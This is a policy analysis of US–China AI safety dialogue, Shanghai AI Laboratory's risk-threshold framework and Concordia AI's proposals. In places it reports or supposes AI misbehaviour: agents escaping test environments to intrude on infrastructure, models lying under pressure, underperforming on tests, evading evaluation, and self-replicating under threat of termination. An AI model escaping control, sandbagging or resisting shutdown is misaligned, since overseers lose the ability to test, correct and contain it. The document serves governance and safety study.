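The two governments ran into this problem in September 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). When a reporter asked about this on 26 September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that Beijing respected the American wording, but did not confirm that China would use it. All three sentences of the reply contain the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能). The state news site China Economic Net used the same term when it described the agreement in *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展*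 (2026).

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, while researchers usually keep the term for AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The difference matters because the White House also announced a channel for "SI incidents". If an AI agent at an American bank malfunctioned and flooded Chinese banks with false payment orders, an American official who took SI to mean AI would report it. A Chinese official who knew the term from research papers might think the channel was for something much more dangerous and not report a similar failure in China.

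Neither official would be acting in bad faith. The two governments could avoid the argument by describing the events that call for an alert, such as an AI system entering a network without its operator's permission, because that description works whatever they call the system.

### What Xiao would put on the agenda

Xiao arranges her proposals under the *International AI Safety Report*'s three groups of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

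#### Misuse

Xiao thinks misuse offers "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation", and she would begin with cyberattacks and biology. On cyberattacks, she wants the two countries to identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists". A negative list sets out what neither side may do and does not restrict anything else. It might rule out releasing an AI agent that spreads between networks without a person's approval. Governments may find such a list easier to accept than a general code of conduct because it interferes less with their other operations.

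Xiao puts these ideas, including the negative list, under misuse "by nonstate actors". But only governments could make and keep such promises, so her proposals would also limit how American and Chinese state hackers use AI.

Her agenda covers biology in much less detail. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (May 2026), Xiao warned that small groups or even individuals might gain biological capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. In September she again named biological misuse as a starting point, but none of her specific measures deals with it.

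She suggests compatible provenance and watermarking tools to counter deepfakes and fraud. Provenance data record a file's origin and edits, while a watermark is a signal hidden in the picture, sound or text itself. Compatible tools would let a Chinese video platform recognise and label a clip from an American video generator, and vice versa. They would help honest users and catch careless ones, but would miss many professional criminals, because a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can often switch the watermark off.

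#### Malfunction

For malfunctions, Xiao sees room for agreement on how to evaluate models, what testing to expect before release, how to report incidents, how to classify risks and what counts as a responsible release. She wants a joint technical working group to meet regularly so that experts can exchange experience as the models change. Regular meetings would be useful because a test may become too easy for new models within months.

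The US government has shown interest in part of this. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xiao also wants safe places for scientists to talk, either online or in third countries. She argues that researchers should be able to compare methods and disagree openly without worrying that their attendance will make later travel difficult or cause trouble for their employers. The CISS–Brookings dialogue already works roughly this way, but a technical working group would need engineers from the companies that build the models. They would have more to lose than university scholars, because explaining how a model failed a test may also reveal to competitors how the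 company trained it.

In May, Xiao had also suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI-related scenarios. Concordia AI summarised this proposal in its newsletter (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). In a parallel exercise, each government could work through the same hypothetical crisis separately, and the two could then compare their responses. Without much effort, they might learn, for example, that each had expected the other to call first.

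#### Systemic risk

The third group covers the protection of children and AI's effects on employment and education. Xiao thinks it may be the least politically sensitive group and so the easiest place to show goodwill. She is probably right, but these subjects are easy partly because each country can deal with them alone. The main benefit of cooperation would be evidence about how each other's policies work. For example, China has banned AI partners for minors, and American officials considering a similar rule could learn from the results. Success on these subjects would be only weak evidence that the two countries could handle a runaway AI agent together.

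### When a failure looks like an attack

Xiao argues for emergency contact points because one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate. In May, she wrote that governments may find it harder to tell the two apart as AI becomes more autonomous and opaque. In September, she added that they may also have little time and little information.

An AI agent might escape from an American company's test of its hacking skills, get into the control system of a port in Ningbo and stop the cranes. Engineers at the port would see a fast and skilful intrusion from a server in Virginia, but couldn't tell whether it came from an intelligence agency, a criminal gang or a failed experiment. If an American official called within the hour, identified the server and said when the company would disconnect it, the Chinese side could check both details, whereas the same explanation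 would sound like an excuse if it came only after China complained.

A real attacker could also claim that the attack was an accident, so an alert is most convincing when it comes early and contains details the other side can verify. The company has to notice the escape and tell its government at once, and the official who takes the call has to understand what the company is describing. This is a practical reason to close the gap Xiao sees between expertise and authority.

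Xiao also cites a real incident, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. She sees this as evidence that international cooperation matters when AI fails unexpectedly. The incident is good evidence that an agent can escape from a test, but weaker evidence for cooperation between governments, because the defenders could have downloaded the model without asking anybody in China for help.

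Relevant agencies in each country would designate the contact points as a modest first step, and more formal crisis arrangements could develop later. Xiao would like the two governments to notify each other of serious safety incidents, unexpected behaviour in frontier models, major AI-enabled cyber events, large infrastructure failures and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

Vulnerabilities may be the hardest of these subjects, because a government that finds a flaw in a rival's software may prefer to keep it secret and use it. But failing to discuss flaws can also do harm. Xiao mentions that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally. A trusted channel would give the American side a chance to explain or fix such a problem before it became another dispute.

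### Sun Chenghao's longer list

In the centre's June 2026 collection, CISS fellow Sun Chenghao also proposed an agenda for the two countries. His list is broader than Xiao's.

| Subject | Xiao, September 2026 | Sun, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and other non-state users | Joint action against misuse | A shared risk to assess |
| Cyberattacks | Protected infrastructure; negative lists | Not listed |
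| Biological misuse | A starting point, without specific measures | A shared risk to assess |
| Failures of advanced models | Evaluation, testing and a working group | Assessment of loss of control, poor interpretability and made-up answers |
| Deepfakes | Compatible watermarks; coordinated responses | A shared risk to assess |
| Emergency contacts | Between designated agencies | Not listed |
| Jobs and education | Practical cooperation | Dialogue on retraining, education and inequality |
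| Children | Protection in the AI era | Not listed |
| Climate and public health | Not listed | Pilot projects within UN frameworks |
| Gap between rich and poor countries | Not listed | Sharing open-source technology and basic algorithms |
| Ethics and law | Not listed | Human control of critical decisions; responsibility for harm |

On military AI, Xiao has proposed confidence-building measures, while Sun wants other nuclear powers to accept the US–Chinese principle of human control over nuclear weapons.

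Most of Sun's additions are uses of AI rather than dangers from it. He suggests joint projects on climate monitoring, farming and forecasting the spread of infectious diseases, and wants the two countries to present AI to the UN as a global public good that benefits every country. These proposals are close to the Foreign Ministry's Action Plan, even though Sun, like Xiao, is writing about relations with the United States. The intended reader therefore only partly explains why some lists are narrower than others. Xiao mainly wants to prevent a crisis, while Sun also wants to improve the relationship and hopes that "technological competitors" might come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers".

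Joint climate projects could do a lot of good, but they would improve AI safety only indirectly, if officials and scientists who had worked together on floods later found it easier to trust each other. That could take years, whereas the governments could appoint emergency contacts almost immediately.

Sun insists that he does not want a "G2" in which China and the United States run the world's AI. Chinese experts disagree about how exclusive the talks should be. In May 2026, scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could drive other countries towards effective governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against a closed club and wanted the Global South included, according to Concordia's newsletter. A deal between two countries would be quicker to reach, but China would have to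 explain to its partners in the new World AI Cooperation Organization why they were left out.

### The official talks so far

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must remain under human control, but the AI talks then lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed to revive them in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent predicted that the talks would start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led trade talks in New York, and their teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Six days later, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When the presidents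 met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the planned November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

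Two weeks before the New York talks, Xiao complained that Beijing had published no clear agenda, which she said left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. The public record supports her. China's announcement in May gave no details of what the talks would cover, while Bessent said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, hinted at a wider range of subjects when he called for a "race to the top" on safety, but that slogan did not give negotiators specific topics to discuss.

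Beijing may have had an agenda that it chose not to publish, as is common in diplomacy. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) cited unnamed sources who described both sides as competing to set the topics for Shenzhen. The China Economic Net commentary suggested limits on the use of AI, control of AI systems, malicious use and sudden dangers, but a commentary does not commit the government. Outside experts such as Xiao and her American colleagues can't easily prepare the technical work if they don't know what the officials plan to discuss.

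### More political than technical?

Xiao claims that the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse are political, based on how much experts already discuss unofficially. But experts can discuss a problem for years without solving it. A better test is to ask what would still be difficult if the two governments trusted each other completely.

Emergency contacts would be easy to set up, since each government would need a telephone number, interpreters and staff on call at all hours. Yet the two countries had no such channel for AI until their presidents took an interest, which supports Xiao's view. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

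Trust would help less with testing, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would fool both American and Chinese evaluators, however much they trusted each other. A negative list has a similar problem, since the two sides would need to find out who had broken it. Xiao argues for contact points on the grounds that governments may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack. That difficulty is largely technical, which fits poorly with her claim that the obstacles are mainly political.

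Politics has more influence over whether experts get to work on these problems. Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still reached their agreement on military decisions, so new restrictions do not always prevent progress.

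But a statement of principle requires little of either side at first, while technical exchanges depend on companies and junior officials, who may be more cautious than a president about working with a rival. Ng (2026) also reported, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that the disputes over chips and export controls continued after the summit.

A dispute over tariffs could also easily interrupt the discussion of AI incidents, because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI. This could happen even if neither side had changed its mind about the dangers of AI. In September their presidents extended the trade truce by only two months. Separate technical meetings, with their own dates and staff, might survive a trade dispute.

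Cai favours a mutual exchange of incident reports and testing methods, but has warned that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Chinese officials might therefore reject a technically sound American test because no Chinese scientist had helped to write it. Xiao's working group could avoid this objection by designing its tests jointly. It could try them first on an open-weight model that both sides had already downloaded, so no company would have to hand over its own.

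## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk thresholds and shared testing

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how a developer can identify a danger, choose thresholds for it, test a model and act on the result. The thresholds are meant to settle in advance which test results should cause alarm, since American and Chinese experts could disagree about this even if they agreed on how to test a model. The laboratory tried the method on 18 models that month and on 13 newer ones in early 2026. The framework is not binding, but developers and regulators in other countries could adopt its thresholds without waiting for a treaty.

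### The AI-45° Law

The idea behind the thresholds appeared slightly earlier, in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that AI's safety should improve at the same rate as its capability. On a graph of safety against capability, equal progress makes a 45-degree line. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, was one of the paper's four authors. The "law" is their goal for how AI should develop, with some room for deviation, and they think capability has in fact raced far ahead of safety. They call the result "crippled AI", meaning powerful systems that developers patch after something goes wrong.

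A red line on the graph marks the region where capability exceeds safety by enough to make a catastrophe possible. Yang and colleagues took their examples of red lines from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series that later produced the Shanghai Consensus. The statement's red lines cover AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. Models below the yellow line, the early-warning threshold, need only basic testing, while those above it need much stricter checks. Yang and colleagues present the yellow line as an extension of existing schemes such as the responsible scaling policy of Anthropic, an American AI company.

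However, the law is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because its graph has no units. Testers can count the hacking tasks a model completes, but they have no equivalent number for how safe it is, so nobody can work out whether a company is following a line of 45 degrees or 20.

It also gives no figure for research funding, and equal progress would not necessarily mean equal budgets. If someone invented a common scale, and a ten-point gain cost 100 million yuan in capability research and 300 million in safety research, keeping the two in step would take three times as much money for safety. That spending would only stop the gap from growing. If safety is already far behind, as Yang and colleagues believe, it has to improve faster than capability for a while, or capability progress has to slow down. Their technical proposals are all ways to make safety improve faster.

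The paper is clearer about what to fund, and sorts safety research into three layers. The first trains models to imitate human values, the second lets people trace and correct a model's reasoning while it works, and the third has the model examine its own decisions and consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently. In 2024, the paper placed the main training methods of the time in the first two layers and called for new approaches to reach the third. A funder who followed this advice would spend less on filters added after training and more on making reasoning traceable. The third layer carries a risk, because a model that is good at examining its situation may also be good at noticing that it is being tested.

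### One risk, from identification to response

AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety research site, lists the framework's six stages as identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Version 2.0 of the framework sets specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document from Concordia and the Chinese company Z.AI.

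Cyber offence illustrates the stages well because the laboratory has published detailed scores for it. At the identification stage, a developer works out how the harm could happen. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which reports the second round of tests, distinguishes two routes. AI can make a human attacker more effective, or an AI agent can run the attack by itself, from scouting the target to doing the damage.

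Under the framework, the developer sets thresholds by considering the deployment environment (where the model will run), the threat source (who might misuse it) and the enabling capability (what it can do). For an autonomous attack, the red line might be a criminal gang using an AI agent to cut off a city's water. The yellow line would then be a scenario that could lead to that outcome, such as an agent breaking into a defended network without human help.

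In the next stage, analysis, the laboratory runs tests using PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments at four levels of difficulty. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and come from AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, an online summary of the 2026 results.

| Level | What the agent must do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single flaw | Exploit one known vulnerability | 0.590 | 0.410 | 0.350 |
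| Mixed network | Find the vulnerable machines among harmless ones | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.050 |
| Chained attack | Use one break-in to reach the next machine | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.000 |
| Defended system | Get past active defences, such as a firewall | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Overall | | 0.335 | 0.280 | 0.153 |

At the evaluation stage, the developer compares the scores with the thresholds and puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The summary contradicts itself on the most relevant result. According to its text, no model got past professional-grade defences, but its table gives these three models a score of 0.333 for doing so. The table's caption attributes the successes to models with reasoning capabilities, although the same page classes MiniMax-M2.1 as a standard model. If breaking into a defended network is the yellow line, all three models would be yellow according to the table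 and green according to the text. A score of 0.333 would be consistent with one success in three, so each model's zone could depend on a single break-in.

A developer can put a green-zone model into routine use while continuing to monitor it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, perhaps to a few vetted security companies at first. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. This goes further than the AI-45° paper, because a suspension would slow the growth of capabilities.

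Because a controlled release is hardly possible for an open-weight model such as MiniMax-M2.1, Tse and colleagues want developers to set more conservative triggers for these models. The same 0.333 result might warrant more caution with MiniMax-M2.1 than with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 is better at hacking overall. Tse and colleagues also add a fourth question to the original three, about the resilience of the society that would suffer the attack.

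Mitigation can improve that resilience. Liu and colleagues had one AI agent search a computer system for flaws while a second agent repaired them. AI45Lab reports that after several rounds the defence succeeded about 90% of the time, without interrupting the service. Such repairs would help the water company, but the model would be as dangerous as before to anyone who had not made them.

In the last stage, governance, a company decides who is responsible internally and what to tell the public. The laboratory also recommends regular re-evaluation, and AI45Lab calls for "versioned assessments".

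### What the tests found in 2025 and 2026

The laboratory's first round of tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and the other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers first measured general ability with 12 standard benchmarks in subjects such as coding and mathematics, then tested for seven kinds of risk. The second round, with models available by 31 January 2026, updated the assessments of five of those risks.

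| Risk | What the tests measured | Result, July 2025 | New in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; attacking simulated systems | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models yellow | Newer models; training to resist persuasion |
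| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to follow a developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that pick up unsafe habits and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying a working version of itself to another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under threat of termination |
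| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone given | No update |

No model crossed a red line in 2025, but newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

Some of the colour ratings are also much better supported than others. The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry, and wrote that a stronger conclusion would need detailed threat modelling. It gave collusion no colour because a model's capability alone does not determine that risk. The deception tests affect how far all the other results can be trusted, since a model that hides its abilities could wrongly be rated green on hacking.

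In the second round, Liu and colleagues found that models often solved a hacking puzzle on the first try or not at all. After an error, they rarely corrected themselves or changed strategy, and they failed at tasks that needed extended planning. Contaminating 1–5% of the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. Safety reminders offered only superficial protection when agents had picked up unsafe habits.

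The persuasion results look the most dramatic, with reported success rates of 82–99%, but AI45Lab counted any shift in the intended direction as a success. A person who moved from 50% to 51% support for a policy would count the same as one who changed sides completely. The laboratory also used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train models to resist persuasion. This cut the shift in the models' opinions by up to 62% without weakening their general abilities, but it protects AI agents from manipulation by other AIs and does not protect people.

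Both rounds of test results are now dated. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that the risk indices on Concordia's separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A government assessing the threat of AI hackers today should not rely on a green result from July 2025 or a score from the following winter, but it could still use the laboratory's method to test newer models.

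### What the laboratory has asked of others

The laboratory has published much that foreigners could use but has made fewer explicit requests of them. Its clearest request is in the AI-45° paper, where Yang and colleagues wrote that it is essential to build a scientific consensus on AI risks and on where early-warning thresholds should lie. They also described AI safety as a global public good that needs effective governance and safeguards. CnAISDA made the same call less than two months later.

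The two test reports make a broader appeal for "collective action" through "transparent, collaborative risk management", in nearly identical sentences at the end of their introductions. Neither introduction names a partner, a forum or a joint project, so a foreign scientist who wanted to collaborate would have to contact the laboratory with a proposal.

Zhou has had plenty of chances to make such proposals in person. In July 2024 he joined Yoshua Bengio and Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, at a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI hosted at the World AI Conference. He returned to Concordia's forum in 2026 alongside Bengio, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, where the subjects included open-weight models, recursive self-improvement and global governance. These meetings show that foreign scientists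 can easily reach Zhou, but they don't show that he proposed joint research. Concordia AI's announcement of the 2026 forum's themes mentions no joint project.

Shared evaluations, open tools and joint research are therefore at different stages:

- **Shared evaluations.** The appeals for consensus and collaboration come close to asking for these, but the laboratory has so far done the testing and invited others to act on the findings. It could offer PACEbench to a foreign institute as a common test.
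- **Open tools.** Here the exchange already works in one direction. Besides the British institute's Inspect, the laboratory used another open-source program, OpenCompass, for most of its general benchmarks in 2025.
- **Joint research.** The training method against persuasion and the pair of attacking and repairing agents would both suit a joint project, but the introductions that present them do not propose one. Scientists from several countries have listed common research priorities elsewhere, in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

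Laboratories elsewhere may already be using the framework. A Tsinghua University web page describes the study (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name the institutions or explain what they adopted. "Adopted" could mean anything from applying the thresholds to citing the study.

The laboratory could test models that American companies already sell without American cooperation. It would need the companies' help only to test unreleased models or versions without safeguards, which they would be very unlikely to hand over, so leaving the companies out of the appeals may have been realistic.

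### What rivals could compare safely

Laboratories can share their rules for turning test results into a verdict without revealing anything dangerous, and comparing those rules would settle some disagreements. PACEbench's overall scores fit a formula that gives 20% of the weight to single flaws, 30% each to mixed networks and chained attacks, and 20% to defended systems. MiniMax-M2.1 ranks seventh of the ten models in the table under that formula, but would rank fourth if all four levels counted equally. Two laboratories should therefore exchange the score for each level, along with the weights, the number of attempts and the exact version of the model.

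Sharing the cyber tests is harder but possible. PACEbench uses real software flaws that are already in public catalogues, so a description of an environment would help an attacker less than a newly discovered flaw would. The laboratories should not share working attack code. They would also want to withhold some environments from developers. They could exchange old environments after replacing them with new ones.

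Rival laboratories could compare rankings from their biology tests without sharing the questions. Anyone can download the 13 open models from the 2025 study, so a British laboratory could test them with its own secret questions and send Shanghai only the resulting ranking. Similar rankings would give each side some reason to trust the other's test. A large difference could reveal that the tests measure different things. For example, a model that ranked second in Shanghai and eleventh in Britain might have detailed knowledge of pathogens but usually refuse to discuss them, if one test scored knowledge and the other scored refusal. The Shanghai laboratory's biology tests measure both, so it would have to report the two results separately.

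A deception test, such as a question that gives a model an incentive to lie about a sales figure, is harmless to people. But once it is online, it may end up in the training data of the next model, which could learn to recognise it. Laboratories could exchange such tests privately and agree not to publish them.

Scores can also be sensitive. A criminal can use a ranking of open-weight models by hacking ability to choose which one to download, and the laboratory's summary includes such a ranking. For the most dangerous abilities, governments could exchange only the colour of the zone, but this would reveal little about how the testers reached it. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) called for coordinated evaluations whose evidence would be "comparable, interpretable and reviewable", and a colour alone hardly meets any of these criteria.

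Each laboratory could instead let a few scientists from the other read its questions on site and watch some of the tests, without taking copies home. This would work best between countries with skilled testers, and many governments would have nobody to send. The World Internet Conference's experts assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting up institutions.

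## Concordia AI's proposals for safety as a global public good

Concordia AI, the independent organisation that wrote the risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants countries to treat AI safety as a global public good and jointly fund more of it. A government without its own testers could still use results that others publish for free. Since late 2025, Concordia AI has also published its own comparisons of Chinese and foreign models.

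### Between Chinese institutions and foreign researchers

Concordia describes itself as a social enterprise and has offices in Beijing and Singapore. It advises on AI safety and governance, supports people who work on safety in China and promotes international cooperation. Its profile in a paper it co-wrote in 2025 names no funders. This omission is unfortunate because outsiders can't judge who might influence its work, and an organisation that promotes international cooperation needs both sides to trust it.

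Concordia AI is unusually well placed to introduce people to each other. Brian Tse, its founder and chief executive, attended the Bletchley summit in 2023. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the interim edition two years earlier. Tse also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a research agenda with 29 authors, most of them Western.

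Foreign researchers often don't know who in China works on their subject. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) could help them find people to contact. It counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them.

At Concordia's Shanghai forum in July 2024, a city official gave the opening remarks. Wei Kai of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, then discussed safety testing with Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body founded by American AI companies. Wei argued that independent testers provide a public good because they lower the cost of safety for the whole industry. Meserole wanted a "shared vocabulary" so that everyone would use terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) in the same way.

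Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed at the same forum that China and the United States begin with "safety in parallel". Experts in each country would compare good practice first, and their leaders might reach an agreement later. Most of Concordia's work since then fits that approach, though Tse had asked governments for more two months before the forum.

### Three requests in Seoul

Tse spoke in the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. His starting point was uncertainty. The interim scientific report had found that AI might turn out very well or very badly, even in the near future, so he thought governments should take precautions before they had proof of a danger. He made three main requests, which Concordia AI published in full:

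- **Red lines.** Countries should agree on which risks are intolerable. Tse suggested building on the Bletchley Declaration and on the five red lines that the International Dialogues on AI Safety had recently agreed in Beijing. He also asked the authors of the scientific report to extend their section on dangerous science from biology to chemistry and other fields.
- **A testing network.** Testers should continuously look for early warnings in every major centre of frontier AI development. The network could include national AI safety institutes and other organisations that test in the public interest.
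- **Response protocols.** If a model crossed a risk threshold, agreed measures would follow, such as more safety research, assurances from the developer and human oversight until somebody had shown the model to be safe. Poorer countries would get special support to withstand the risks.

The second request was worded broadly enough to include China, which had no safety institute at the time. Tse pointed out that one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were already testing for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into doing what it would otherwise refuse.

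Development is less prominent in these remarks than in the government's Global AI Governance Action Plan. Tse mentioned the UN's development goals only at the end, saying AI could help achieve them if humanity first prevented the worst risks.

Progress since then has been uneven.

| Request in May 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Common red lines | Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory have published red lines that developers can adopt voluntarily |
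| More attention to chemistry | The international scientific report covers chemical weapons, and Concordia tests models for chemical risks |
| A testing network that includes China | The network of safety institutes began without China; Concordia compares models from several countries by itself |
| Shared response protocols | China and the United States have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but had not publicly explained by mid-November what would follow an alert |
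| Support for poorer countries | China has promised training and other aid, mostly for using AI |

Concordia's later work asks less of governments and offers more to the people who build and test models. Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* describes a 2025 UN conference panel, which Tse joined, on turning principles for advanced AI into practical policy. In early 2026, the programme for an event in Singapore put Concordia's monitoring of AI risks alongside the Shanghai framework and the international scientific report, according to SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety 2026*. By July 2026, Concordia had added "agentic AI" to the title of its Shanghai forum.

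This change makes sense for a small organisation, which can publish a threshold but can't create a network of national institutes. However, a developer can ignore a voluntary threshold, whereas the protocols Tse wanted in Seoul would have settled the response in advance.

### Why countries would pay too little for safety

The phrase "global public good" was already popular when Concordia's staff helped write a paper about it. A Chinese report presented in Shanghai in July 2024 applied it to AI safety, as did a statement by Chinese and Western scientists in Venice that September. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels begins his account of the Venice meeting with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war.

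People have used "global public good" to describe different things. The scientists in Venice meant safety measures and ways to verify them, while the Shanghai report concentrated on the ability to govern AI. The English version of China's Action Plan applies the phrase to AI itself. A government that regards AI as the public good will want open access to models and computing power. One that regards safety as the public good will want shared tests and warnings, and might support them while restricting chip exports.

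*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) explores what "global public good" should mean when applied to AI safety. Tse and Ng are two of the 16 authors, two others work at Chinese universities, and most of the rest are at Western institutions. According to a note, the authors do not necessarily agree with every point, so the paper should not be treated as Concordia's official position.

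Economists define a public good as one that is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from benefiting. A stable climate is both. Ocean fish are non-excludable because it is hard to keep boats away, but they are rivalrous because each catch leaves fewer fish. An academic journal is non-rivalrous, but its publisher can lock out people who don't pay.

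Published safety knowledge nearly has both properties of a public good. If a British team publishes a way to detect when a model is lying, a laboratory in Nairobi can use it without depriving the British team of it. But the laboratory also needs computers and skilled staff, which are scarce and which others can withhold, so sharing the method is only part of making Kenya safer.

The difficulty is getting anyone to pay. Suppose a reliable test of whether AI models help people make pathogens would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five countries. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost. But no country would pay $10 million to gain $4 million, and each would rather wait for another to develop the test and then use it for free. Economists call this free-riding. Companies have the same problem, since a developer pays for its safety research while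 much of the benefit goes to the public and its competitors.

If the test is worth $12 million to one of the five countries, that country should develop it even without contributions from the others, who would benefit anyway. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the term "privileged group" for states in this position, and think great powers might sometimes provide safety out of self-interest. Rivalry makes this less likely. If Washington and Beijing each fear that the other will spend on offensive AI while it spends on safety itself, both may spend less on safety than they would like.

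The best way to share the work depends on the kind of safety:

- A breakthrough, such as a method for proving that a program behaves correctly, needs to happen only once. It makes sense to concentrate money on the teams most likely to achieve it.
- Monitoring is only as good as its weakest link, because an unsafe model in one country can harm people in others. On this reasoning, training testers in Laos also protects China.
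- Common standards need contributions from many countries, or developers may move to wherever the rules are lightest.

The framing also has drawbacks, which Blomquist and colleagues discuss. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and governments that control the most advanced AI may find it easier to avoid theirs. Companies might also invest less in safety if they expected to have to give away the results. Developing countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their growth, as many suspected limits on carbon emissions would. The UN climate treaty dealt with this by giving countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle that would suit AI reasonably well, since only a few countries build frontier models.

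### What to study first

The research agenda in the paper consists mostly of questions about institutions. Some are very broad, such as which human freedoms advanced AI threatens most. Four of the narrower ones follow directly from the economic argument:

1. Which safety measures are really public goods, and which can a company keep to itself through patents or trade secrets?
2. How could countries pay for safety research without letting free-riders leave the bill to others?
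3. How can outsiders distinguish real safety improvements from "safety-washing", the habit of describing more capable AI as safer AI?
4. How can countries verify and share safety advances without exposing information that they have good reason to protect?

The third question probably deserves priority because the answers to the others depend on it. If the managers of a common fund can't distinguish safety research from ordinary product development, they could subsidise the AI companies that need help least.

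### When safety research has other uses

The argument for sharing is strongest when a discovery improves only safety, but many discoveries do more than that. Safety research can also make AI more powerful, and some safety measures only work with powerful AI. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox".

Concordia AI's proposals treat work such as shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and auditing tools as easy to separate from capability research, and work on alignment and model reliability as harder to separate. Evaluation frameworks appear in both groups, depending on how much sophisticated AI reasoning they require.

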